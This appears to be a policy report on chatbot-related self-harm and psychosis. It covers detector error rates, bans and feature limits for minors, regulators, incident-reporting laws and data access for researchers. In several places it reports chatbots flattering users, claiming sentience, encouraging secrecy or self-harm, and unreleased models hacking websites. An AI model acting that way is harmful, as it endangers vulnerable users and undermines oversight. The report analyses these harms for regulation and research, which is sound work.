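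Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. Clinicians wrote 100 conversations to test the detector in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, and about a fifth of them contained signs of self-harm. The detector correctly identified which ones did. But only about 80 conversations had no signs of self-harm, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 5%. Among the million users, that rate would produce almost 50,000 false alerts, and only about 3% of all alerts would be correct even if the detector flagged everyone at risk. The detector was also worse at detecting bad chatbot responses to self-harm, missing about a quarter of them.

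The right response depends on what happens to the 88% of flagged people who are not at risk:

| Response | What a false alarm costs | Acceptable when 12% of alerts are right? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask how the user is, or show a helpline | Some annoyance | Yes |
| Reply more carefully for the rest of the conversation | A less useful chat | Yes |
| Have trained staff read the conversation | A stranger sees private messages | Yes, if users know about it beforehand |
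| Notify a contact the user chose | Embarrassment and worry | Only after human review |
| Notify a parent | Conflict at home, or danger if the parent is abusive | Only after human review |
| Lock the account | Loss of a work tool, or of someone's only confidant | No |
| Send the police | A frightening and sometimes dangerous visit | No, unless a person has confirmed an immediate threat to life |

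Human review makes the remaining alerts much more likely to be correct. If reviewers kept 90% of the correct alerts and dismissed 95% of the false ones (invented figures), 1,215 correct alerts and 499 false ones would remain, so about 71% would be correct. But the two stages together would miss 285 of the 1,500 people at risk, up from 150 before review.

Reviewing alerts also takes a lot of labor. The same detector, running on 1.2 billion users, would produce 13.6 million alerts a week. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 28,000 full-time staff. OpenAI says it has a small team for its trusted-contact alerts, so it must either flag far fewer people or review only a small share of its users. It hasn't said how many alerts it sends or how many are correct.

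A stricter detector would need fewer reviewers. At 99.9% specificity and the same sensitivity, 57% of alerts would be correct. But raising the threshold usually means missing more people at risk, particularly those who only hint at it.

### Objections to harm reduction

Some researchers object that alerts and helplines come too late. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and followed some of them over six months with diaries and further interviews. Most had started with practical tasks, such as work assignments, and gradually began confiding in the chatbot without noticing. One realized this only when wondering why a conversation had been so upsetting. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that companies should be accountable for features such as constant validation, as well as for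 how a chatbot handles a crisis.

Crisis measures can still be worthwhile even though, as critics rightly point out, suicide detectors will not catch dependence. Naloxone doesn't treat addiction, but it saves lives by reversing opioid overdoses. The critics' objection is stronger as a complaint about priorities if a company advertises its emergency alerts but does nothing about its model's tendency to flatter users.

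User controls draw a similar complaint, familiar from gambling, that they make customers responsible for protecting themselves from the product. That is true of ChatGPT's optional safeguard, which even NPR's reporters had trouble finding. It would work better if ChatGPT offered it to every new user, as Holly Wilcox, a suicide-prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, suggested to NPR. Some choices should still be left to users, such as which friend to call, though OpenAI could make its model less sycophantic without asking them.

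Monitoring could also stop people from confiding. One of the 18 participants felt no shame with a chatbot but sensed judgement even from people who weren't judging. Mock and colleagues cite research showing that adolescents often fear that telling a professional about self-harm will lead to a call to their parents. If teenagers learned that ChatGPT also alerts parents, some would stop mentioning suicide to it, and the number of alerts would fall even though no one was safer. An alert to a trusted contact whom the user has chosen, and who sees no transcript, is less of a deterrent than an alert to a parent. Nobody appears to have measured how much either one deters users. A company could introduce alerts in randomly chosen regions first and compare how often users bring up suicide there and elsewhere, although a drop could also mean that fewer users were suicidal. An anonymous survey in the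 same regions would help show whether users were less suicidal or just less willing to mention it.

The most serious objection to restrictions is that some people have no other support. In a study of 18 volunteers who already relied on chatbots, one could not afford a $200 therapy session or even a discounted online rate, and another wished for a person to talk to but had only "a bot". Such a sample can't show how many people benefit, and heavy users may be wrong about what is good for them. But the objection still counts against locking accounts, and it's a reason to pair any time limit with a real alternative, such as a staffed text line that is open at night.

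### Bans for minors or safer design

Public health policies often combine harm reduction for adults with prohibition for children. Britain offers adult smokers nicotine patches and forbids shops to sell cigarettes to 15-year-olds. A ban on companion chatbots for minors would therefore be consistent with harm reduction for adults.

Supporters of a ban argue that safer design has been tried and has fallen short. After its October test, the Youth AI Safety Institute called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer them a safe product. In the SAFE-Teen results, even the best chatbot with the protective prompt failed 7.5% of the time. A ban also needs no detector and no guess about which teenagers are vulnerable, and parents can understand it without reading a list of settings.

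Opponents reply that bans cut young people off from help and are easy to evade. ITIF argues that lawmakers are copying age checks and blanket bans that failed on social media. It recommends parental controls and safeguards against documented harms instead. A 16-year-old can switch to a general-purpose chatbot or lie about her age, and checking ages properly would also end anonymous use for adults.

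New York restricted companion chatbots for minors without banning them. The law that the governor signed in October prohibits about a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. In June, Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) had described what appears to be the same bill as a ban on offering companion chatbots to minors. From 1 January 2027, the chatbot may not suggest that it has emotions or a real relationship with the child, flatter the child or encourage secrecy. Common Sense Media's founder called the law the strongest of its kind in the country. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told Levy that several categories are vague. For example, it may be hard to say whether telling a 14-year-old that her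 poem is beautiful counts as flattery.

A feature ban keeps the useful parts of a chatbot and targets the behaviour that researchers have most reason to suspect of causing harm. Like a full ban, though, it works only if the company knows who is under 18. Applying the same rules to everyone would avoid that problem, and adults in the early stages of psychosis need protection from flattery at least as much as teenagers do. But it would also take romantic companions away from adults who enjoy them and come to no harm, so it makes sense to apply the rules on flattery and secrecy to all users and restrict romance only for minors.

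A full ban is easier to defend for companion apps than for general-purpose chatbots, which teenagers also use for homework and health questions. It's also easier to defend for a 10-year-old than for a 17-year-old. But nobody yet knows whether banned teenagers return to their friends or switch to another chatbot. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025 could help answer that, if researchers can find enough former users and ask them what they did next.

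## Who should regulate chatbot harms and what must be reported

A ban on companion chatbots for minors, or a rule against chatbots flattering them, needs an authority to enforce it. Health agencies, consumer protection agencies, technology regulators and courts all have some claim to that role. The choice of authority also affects how much anyone learns about the harms, because each collects different information.

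### The case for a health regulator

Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) compares chatbots with drugs and medical devices. In the United States, a new drug takes about nine years to reach the market and a new device about seven, because the FDA first requires evidence of safety and effectiveness. The FDA can also remove a product that turns out to be harmful. A software company, by contrast, can release a chatbot to millions of people with very little oversight.

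The commentary argues that companion chatbots threaten children's health because they lack safeguards, have addictive features and take the place of real relationships. If lawmakers treated these chatbots as a health threat, they could more easily justify strong measures, such as barring minors from using them.

The contrast is fair, because a company would need trials to sell a pill for loneliness but needs only an app store listing to offer a chatbot for it. But the commentary overstates the evidence when it says some chatbots induce psychosis, which no reported case has established. Requiring years of testing before release would also work poorly for chatbots, because the company would probably replace the tested version before the trial ended.

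Counting harms and approving products are also separate jobs. In the 2019 vaping outbreak, the CDC and state health departments counted and interviewed patients, while the FDA regulated e-cigarettes. A health department could likewise count chatbot harms without any power over which chatbots go on sale.

### Consumer protection agencies, technology regulators and courts

Consumer protection agencies can act without new laws, because existing rules against unfair and deceptive practices apply to most products. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, lists several examples. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 over design features that the state says hook minors. In June, Florida sued OpenAI, claiming that the company promoted ChatGPT in a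 way that led people to believe the chatbot had clinical expertise.

To prove deception, Florida has to show that OpenAI misled its customers, but it does not have to show that ChatGPT made any of them ill. Such cases are therefore easier to bring, but they do not produce a count of people harmed. JCOTS also warns that state attorneys general often lack the staff and money to enforce chatbot laws.

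Professional licensing is another route to regulation. Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a chatbot character, Emilie, that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry".

The argument for a technology regulator is that regulating chatbots requires understanding how they work. JCOTS points out that without a technical agency to write detailed rules, nobody can clarify phrases such as "reasonable efforts" in state chatbot laws. In a comment to the FDA, researchers from Stanford HAI (2025) and two other universities proposed an independent evaluator for chatbots that people use for mental health. Their model is the US standards agency NIST, which tests facial recognition software that companies submit. Such an evaluator could find out which chatbots encourage delusions, but not how many users become ill.

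Courts can examine one case in depth and compensate a family. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five lawsuits over deaths. But courts act only after the harm, and only for people who sue, which someone who has gradually lost touch with friends is unlikely to do. Many cases also settle before a court rules on the cause, as a Florida mother's case against Character.AI did.

JCOTS suggests that companies report adverse incidents to Virginia's health and behavioural health departments, and that the attorney general investigate violations and impose fines. This division is sensible because health departments know how to count cases of harm and attorneys general know how to litigate. But Virginia would still have no agency with the technical expertise to oversee AI.

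### Objections to a health approach

A case definition that requires actual harm, and not just heavy use, would largely answer the objection that a health approach medicalizes ordinary behaviour. There is no evidence that most people who use chatbots for companionship are ill. If an agency treated every long conversation as a hazard, lonely people might hide a harmless habit from their doctors. Health agencies already oversee things that healthy people use, such as drinking water, without treating those people as patients.

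Another objection is that regulation would burden speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. JCOTS describes an ongoing debate about whether a chatbot's replies count as speech and whether users have a right to receive them. In May 2025, at an early stage of the Florida mother's lawsuit, a federal judge declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. The case was settled, so no higher court reviewed the question.

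JCOTS recommends regulating design features instead of content. This works for break reminders or a button that makes it easy to leave, but it is harder to apply to flattery, because a rule against flattery restricts what the chatbot writes.

A duty to report hospital admissions should be easier to defend in court than a rule about chatbots' replies, though courts can block reporting duties too. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not require social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. Hospital admissions are more factual and less open to dispute than definitions of hate speech, so a court would be more likely to uphold a duty to report them.

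The third objection is that governments would be acting before anyone has shown that chatbots cause the harm. JCOTS accepts that there is little evidence of causation across whole populations, but replies that waiting is risky too. It cites social media, where companies' voluntary commitments largely failed and a lack of public data delayed action.

This precautionary argument is convincing for reporting duties, which don't stop anyone from using a chatbot and would help supply the missing evidence. It is less convincing for a broad ban, which could take away the only support some people have.

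### Why ChatGPT is not a medical device

Medical device manufacturers already have to report serious harm. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. In Great Britain, it has 15 days to tell the MHRA about most serious incidents. A psychotic episode that put a chatbot user in hospital could be reportable under both sets of rules if the chatbot were a medical device.

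General-purpose chatbots usually aren't medical devices, because both countries classify a product mainly by what its maker intends it for. A flat wooden stick is a medical device if a company sells it for examining throats, but not if it is sold for making ice lollies. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant, so it does not become a medical device when someone asks it for therapy. Regulators can consider a company's advertising as well as its official description of the product, but how customers use the product is rarely enough by itself to make it a medical device.

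The boundary is less clear for other chatbots. The Stanford HAI comment distinguishes among general-purpose chatbots, characters such as Character.AI's "Trauma Therapist", and apps built for mental health. It describes a "legal gray zone" in which companies avoid regulation by calling a product a wellness tool or adding a disclaimer that it does not give medical advice.

In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. Its members considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, and variations such as one sold without a prescription. They discussed what evidence the FDA should require before such a product goes on sale and how to monitor it afterwards. As of May 2026 the FDA had approved no chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder, according to *A pragmatic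 classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. The meeting was about products that claim to treat an illness, so it did not change ChatGPT's regulatory status.

The boundary creates a poor incentive. A company that runs trials and claims its chatbot treats depression has to report serious injuries, but a company that makes no medical claim does not, even if its chatbot has many more users in distress.

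The Stanford HAI comment proposes requiring companies to offer a separate version of their chatbots designated for therapy, with stricter safeguards. That would bring some use under closer oversight, but people who gradually start confiding in a chatbot, like most of those Vecchione and colleagues interviewed, never decide to seek therapy and so might never switch to that version.

### What companies have to report

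Several laws include reporting requirements for AI companies. California's SB 243 and SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, cover companion chatbots. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models. In the EU AI Act, Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose what the EU calls systemic risk, and Article 73 covers high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants.

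| Law | Who reports | Which events | To whom | When | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Companies that offer companion chatbots | Number of crisis referrals, plus suicide protocols | California's Office of Suicide Prevention | Every year from July 2027 | Yes, the office posts the data |
| Adam's Law | Any consumer, voluntarily | Complaints about companion chatbots | California's attorney general | Channel due by January 2028 | The law does not require it |
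| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Only an anonymized annual summary |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to SB 53 | New York State | Within 72 hours, from 2027 | Not the individual reports |
| EU Article 55 | Providers of systemic-risk models | Serious incidents | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No requirement |
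| EU Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | Usually within 15 days, or 10 for a death | No requirement |

The high-risk rules behind Article 73 were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

SB 243 is the only law in the table under which the public will see figures from each company, but the public will learn very little from them. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) limits the report to the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and a description of the company's protocols. An earlier version, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have required independent audits and counts of how often the company detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide.

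The second of those counts would have been especially useful because it measures what the chatbot did. A count of referrals is harder to interpret. It could rise because a company improved its detection or gained users, making its product look more dangerous, and the report does not have to include the number of users.

It is also somewhat unclear which chatbots SB 243 covers. Another California Legislature analysis contrasts companion chatbots such as Replika with "general-use models such as ChatGPT", while LAist's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* reports that ChatGPT is covered. The law's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations, and ChatGPT can do both. The business exemption applies to bots used solely for purposes such as customer service or technical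 assistance, so LAist's reading seems more likely to be right.

Adam's Law, which uses the same definition, is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported it, and the governor signed it on 10 September 2026. Under the enacted text (CalMatters, 2026), when a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the company must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This is more flexible than the rule Lecher reports, that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

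If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, but it does not have to tell the state.

The law provides two ways for other people to report. From July 2027, companies that allow child users must let outsiders report child safety incidents to them. By January 2028, the attorney general must open a channel for complaints about companion chatbots, and this channel is not limited to children. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* calls this an incident reporting mechanism, but the law does not specify what a complaint should contain or require anyone to analyse complaints for patterns.

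Adam's Law also came to require less public disclosure as it went through the legislature. Earlier versions in the CalMatters record required the attorney general to publish an annual report on companies' child safety audits. Under the final law, companies post only a high-level summary of each audit, and any full audit report the attorney general obtains stays confidential.

SB 53 has much faster deadlines. Companies have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to the California Legislature's text. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but officials may share them with other parts of government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025).

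However, SB 53's definition of an incident excludes most chatbot harms. It covers events such as a developer losing control of a model that then injures someone, or harm from a catastrophe. A catastrophe is a single incident, such as a cyberattack, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Separate suicides would not meet that definition, even if a chatbot contributed to 100 of them.

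The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, to include an AI malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health. But reports under the two articles go to different authorities, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that nobody has a duty to combine or publish them.

*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) followed 98 chatbot bills in 34 US states. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) summarizes several laws regulating chatbot behavior. Tennessee prohibits AI systems from posing as licensed mental health professionals. New York has required companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services since November 2025, and Washington will require safety protocols for minors from January 2027.

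Some states also want annual reports. A spring 2026 version of a Colorado bill required companies to report to the attorney general on how they respond to suicidal users. These reports would describe a company's procedures, but not necessarily anyone who was harmed.

Many of these laws concentrate on children. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order that discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempted child safety, and JCOTS says this led several states to focus on minors. Few of the accounts sent to the Human Line Project involved minors, however, so laws written for children could miss most cases like those.

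### One psychotic episode under each law

Daniel, the fictional 24-year-old who believed a chatbot had revealed a hidden law of physics to him, was hospitalized and survived. Suppose he used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT and never mentioned suicide, and that his sister told the company about his hospital stay.

| Law | Would it record Daniel's episode? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | No | Companies report only crisis referrals. If he had received one, it would add one to a total |
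| Adam's Law | Only if someone complains | The company's duties concern children, but his sister could use the attorney general's channel once it opens |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | One person's psychosis is not a critical safety incident |
| EU Article 55 | Possibly | His illness may count as serious harm to health |
| EU Article 73 | No | A general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system |
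| US and UK device rules | No | The chatbot is not a medical device |

Article 55 comes closest. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models gives companies 15 days to report serious harm to health, including mental health. But the company first has to decide whether its model led to the harm. Daniel's case was rated only "possible" on a cautious assessment, so the company might reasonably decide not to report it. A drug company would have to report a serious reaction on suspicion alone.

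If Daniel lived in the United States, none of these laws would require his psychiatrist or the chatbot company to tell a public authority what had happened, even if both knew.

### What the pending proposals would add

A 2026 Virginia bill would have covered Daniel's episode. It would have required companies to report to the attorney general, within 15 days, any death, suicide attempt, severe injury or psychiatric emergency that they knew was linked to their chatbot. The bill applied to adults as well as children and set penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. A second Virginia bill would have required companies to publish an anonymized catalogue of incidents. The legislature passed neither bill and sent both to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for study.

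Together, the two bills would have created something like the Yellow Card scheme, but with reports from companies instead of patients and doctors. The word "linked" would have caused difficulties because about 700 of Virginia's adult chatbot users would have a first psychosis each year even if chatbots had no effect. This estimate uses the invented rate of 20 first psychoses per 100,000 people a year, Virginia's population of about seven million adults, and the finding that roughly half of US adults use chatbots. Companies would hear about only some of these cases, and companies afraid of a fine might report every case they heard about. The attorney general would need epidemiologists to interpret the reports, which is a good reason to send them to a health department as well.

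A bill in the Illinois General Assembly is much narrower. It defines a "child safety incident" as a minor's death or bodily injury, so it would exclude Daniel because of his age, and probably also a 16-year-old with the same delusion.

The federal bills would add less reporting than their number suggests. JCOTS summarizes four, and none of the summaries includes a duty to report individual harms:

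- **GUARD Act:** It would ban minors from AI companions and require companies to verify users' ages.
- **CHATBOT Act:** It would prohibit advertising that implies a chatbot has a professional licence, and the FTC would advise companies on how to comply.
- **KIDS Act:** It would require chatbots to give minors crisis resources and break reminders. The House of Representatives has passed it.
- **SAFE BOTs Act:** It would require break reminders and crisis protocols for minors, and a four-year federal study of how chatbots affect their mental health.

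The SAFE BOTs Act would help epidemiology most, because its study would follow minors over several years. But it would block states from passing laws on the same matters, which could prevent them from trying stronger reporting rules. Any of these bills not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organization, has also asked Congress to act. In *AI chatbots and mental health*, Henry describes AMA letters calling for FTC enforcement of transparency rules, reliable detection of suicide risk and a ban on chatbots diagnosing or treating mental illness. She mentions no duty to report incidents. The proposed ban could even make general-purpose chatbots less likely to fall under the FDA's reporting system, since a company that obeyed it would have another reason to say its product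 is not a medical device.

The AMA also wants limits on how long companies keep sensitive conversations, and a meaningful way for users to delete them. These are reasonable privacy protections, but they make harms harder to investigate. Adam's Law requires companies to preserve some conversations after a child's serious self-harm or death, but has no equivalent requirement for adults. If Daniel deleted his chats when he recovered, his psychiatrist might never find out whether he or the chatbot had first suggested the hidden law of physics.

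## The data regulators need and how they could get it

The central difficulty in studying chatbot harms is that companies hold the data on exposure, health services hold the data on outcomes, and the two are almost never linked. The company behind Daniel's chatbot could see that he used it until the early hours in April and stopped in June. His hospital had a record of admitting a 24-year-old man with delusions in June, but neither had access to the other's records.

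*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that governments should take the lead in connecting data on use with data on harm, because companies have little incentive to share the data and outside researchers rarely get access. It also points out that the data on use may be split among several companies. A companion app may run on another company's model, so both companies process the conversation. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer may leave no record with any company.

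### The minimum data for each task

A regulator does not need every conversation. What it needs depends on the question:

| Task | Minimum data | How to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate rates | Number of users each month, by age group and country | Published totals |
| Measure dose | Each user's minutes, messages and hours of use over many months, under a code instead of a name | Secure access |
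| Treat a model update as a natural experiment | Date of each change, share of users who received it, and weekly counts of warning signs before and after | Published totals |
| Check a company's own estimates | Definition of each warning sign, the detector's error rates, and dates of any changes to it | Published, with secure access to sample conversations |
| Assess a single case | Log excerpt with the surrounding messages, dates and model version | Secure access, with the user's consent |
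| Compare users' later health | A way to match accounts to health records | Secure access |

Regulators need individual records to measure dose because averages hide heavy users. An average of 20 minutes a day could mean that everyone chats for 20 minutes, or that one user in 24 chats for eight hours and the others hardly at all. Monthly totals also can't show whether the heavy users in May are the same people as the heavy users in April.

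### Published totals

The simplest route is for companies to publish the totals themselves. OpenAI published estimates of users in distress in October 2025, but they covered a single week and came without error rates. Publishing the same figures every month, with the same definitions, would be much more useful.

Voluntary publication depends on goodwill, and Stein and colleagues warn that the companies that cooperate most will supply most of the data. This could make an open company look dangerous. Journalists around the world reported OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of users with signs of suicidal planning, but they have no figure to report for a rival that publishes nothing.

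A statistics agency could solve this by collecting the same totals from every company. The UK's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies, and the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets it require businesses to answer its surveys. The number of monthly chatbot users by age would be a modest addition to the data it collects.

### Compulsory information orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to provide information for a study without suspecting them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power, under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, to question Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions. The orders did not cover Anthropic or the company behind Replika.

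The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to reply and required an official to swear to the answers. It covers much of the data in the table above. Companies had to give monthly user numbers for children under 13, teenagers, young adults and people aged 25 or over. They also had to provide the dates of each model, their methods for detecting harm, the number of complaints, and any research linking the product to harm, including A/B tests, so they couldn't submit only favourable studies.

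To measure dose, the FTC asked for the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of minutes of use per day. On a service with 100 million users, five million people would be above the 95th percentile, and these figures would not show whether they chatted for two hours a day or fifteen. The 99.9th percentile would also have been useful, since the reported delusions often involve extreme use. The order specifically requests time-of-day patterns for minors but not for adults.

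A bigger weakness is that the order has no case definition. It defines a "negative impact" as any actual or potential adverse effect related to a chatbot's replies, use or design. Under that wording, one company might count every complaint about a rude reply while another counts only suicide attempts, and both would have answered honestly. The FTC also did not specifically ask for the detectors' error rates.

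Researchers may wait a long time for the results of the FTC's chatbot study. For a similar study, the agency sent orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. It does not appear to have published any findings on chatbots yet. It can report confidential commercial information only in aggregated or anonymous form, so outsiders will not be able to reanalyse the companies' answers.

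The FTC has since moved from studying the industry to investigating it. In October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which gather evidence for possible lawsuits. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The demands followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites, so they may produce little information about users' mental health. A company that might be sued also has a strong reason to volunteer as little as possible.

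### Researcher access under EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, such as assessing risks to users' mental well-being.

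Under Article 40(4), a researcher who wanted to study night-time ChatGPT use and mental health would apply to the regulator in Ireland, where OpenAI has its EU base. The regulator would check that the project concerned a systemic risk in the EU and that the researcher was independent of commercial interests, had disclosed any funding and could protect the data. If satisfied, it would send the request to OpenAI, which could ask for changes if it did not have the data or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The researcher would have to publish the results free of charge.

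Article 40(12) has looser eligibility requirements and covers researchers at nonprofits, but only for data that is already publicly accessible. This helps with studying social media, where many posts are public, but offers little for chatbots because the relevant conversations are private.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the law covers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Someone who spends the night telling ChatGPT about a cosmic mission may never trigger a web search, so a narrow reading of the law might not cover that conversation. The Commission read the law narrowly for Snapchat, which it designated for its social network and not for its private messages. But OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and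 Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as one.

That reading makes sense, because users see one product and the same model writes the replies whether or not it searches the web. But until a regulator or court accepts it, OpenAI could refuse requests for data from ordinary conversations. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to study the AI summaries in Google's search results, which are much closer to what the law was written to cover. Companion chatbots with fewer than 45 million EU users fall outside these rules.

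### Asking users for their chat logs

Users can hand over their own records, so regulators don't have to get them from the company. ChatGPT lets users export their whole history as a file, and EU law gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used this right to get their conversations and uploaded them to a research website. They received $5 for this, plus $2 for a survey. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) describes a larger collection of 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria.

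Suitable long histories are harder to find. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) sought people who had used a chatbot regularly for at least six months and had discussed both everyday life and health with it. Of 281 eligible participants, the researchers screened 203 and used the histories of 22. They built simulated users from these histories and ran them through 60 sessions with a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions. In some runs, the simulated user had a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, halfway through. The chatbot rarely gave plainly unproductive advice, but it often pushed next steps before the user was ready and failed to follow up. Researchers can use this method to study a crisis in a realistic setting without putting a real person through one.

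People who donate logs differ from those who don't. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 Character.AI users who shared their logs were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer, confided in them more and had lower well-being. (The paper is inconsistent about whether they also used chatbots more intensively.) The researchers adjusted for these differences by using the survey answers to estimate how likely each person was to donate. This method can't easily account for something the survey didn't measure, such as shame about a particular conversation.

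### What the Stanford logs show

Even people who report psychological harm from chatbots will sometimes share their conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026), a study led from Stanford University, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 such people. The researchers found participants through an online survey, the Human Line Project and journalists.

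Reading that many messages closely would have taken years, so the researchers described 28 behaviours, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a language model look for them in every message. To check the model's accuracy, they labelled 560 messages themselves. The model matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57, compared with 0.61 among the raters themselves.

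They also read every message the model flagged as suicidal or violent. They found that 69 of the 81 suicidal flags were correct, but only 82 of the 133 violent flags were. A regulator could therefore use such a tool to choose which messages to read, but would need human checks to count threats of violence.

The logs contain information that no hospital record would. The chatbots claimed or implied they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too. When users mentioned suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time.

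None of these percentages applies to chatbot users in general, because everyone in the study had reported harm and could share a log, or had a relative who could. The researchers also left out logs without signs of delusions, so they could not find out how often heavy use ends harmlessly. They had no diagnoses for the participants, and only four participants gave their age or gender. The study does show that researchers can collect and analyse such logs without a company's permission.

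Researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) plan a study that would add the missing medical information. It would compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric history and treatment records, according to López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Karthik Sarma, a UCSF psychiatrist, hopes to find markers in the logs that could predict an acute crisis.

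The UCSF case of the woman who believed she was communicating with her dead brother shows what combining chat logs with clinical information can add. Her log showed that ChatGPT had warned her that a full download of her brother's consciousness was impossible. But after she urged it to use "magical realism energy", it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". Her doctors also knew about her lost sleep and stimulant use, which the log alone might not have revealed.

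The researchers could use dates from both sources to see whether symptoms came before heavy use. But the study will include only patients who reached a psychiatric service, kept their logs and agreed to share them, so it can't estimate the risk to ordinary users.

### A query that leaves the records where they are

The FDA can study medical records without collecting them. In its Sentinel system, insurers and health systems keep their patients' records on their own computers but arrange them in a common format. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre sends each organisation the same program to run on its own records. The organisations return only the results, usually as totals.

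In 2012, Sentinel's pilot version helped the FDA investigate many reports of serious bleeding in people taking dabigatran, a new blood thinner. A query found that new users of dabigatran did not bleed more often than new users of warfarin, the older drug, which suggested that doctors were quicker to report problems with the new one. But the comparison was crude, and a later study of Medicare patients found more bleeding in the gut and less in the brain with dabigatran than with warfarin.

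Chatbots present an extra problem because the companies that run them have records of exposure but not of outcomes. An insurer pays for both the prescription and the hospital stay, so it already has records of both for the same patient. With chatbots, someone has to match the company's records to a hospital's before anyone can count outcomes among users.

Suppose a health agency asks whether people who chat heavily at night are more likely to develop psychosis (all the figures are invented). The query could work like this:

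1. The agency sets the definitions. Heavy night use means at least two hours between midnight and 5 a.m. on ten nights in a month. The outcome is a first hospital diagnosis of psychosis in the next 90 days.
2. The company and the hospitals in three regions turn each person's name and date of birth into a code, using the same secret key. The same person gets the same code from both.
3. The company labels each code "heavy" or "other", and the hospitals label each code "case" or "no case". They send only the codes and labels to a separate linkage centre, which does not have the key.
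4. The centre matches the codes, counts the people in each group, deletes the matched list and sends the agency the totals.

| Region | Heavy night users | Cases among them | Other users | Cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 30,000 | 7 | 700,000 | 36 |
| Central | 20,000 | 4 | 500,000 | 24 |
| South | 10,000 | 1 | 240,000 | 12 |
| Total | 60,000 | 12 | 1,440,000 | 72 |

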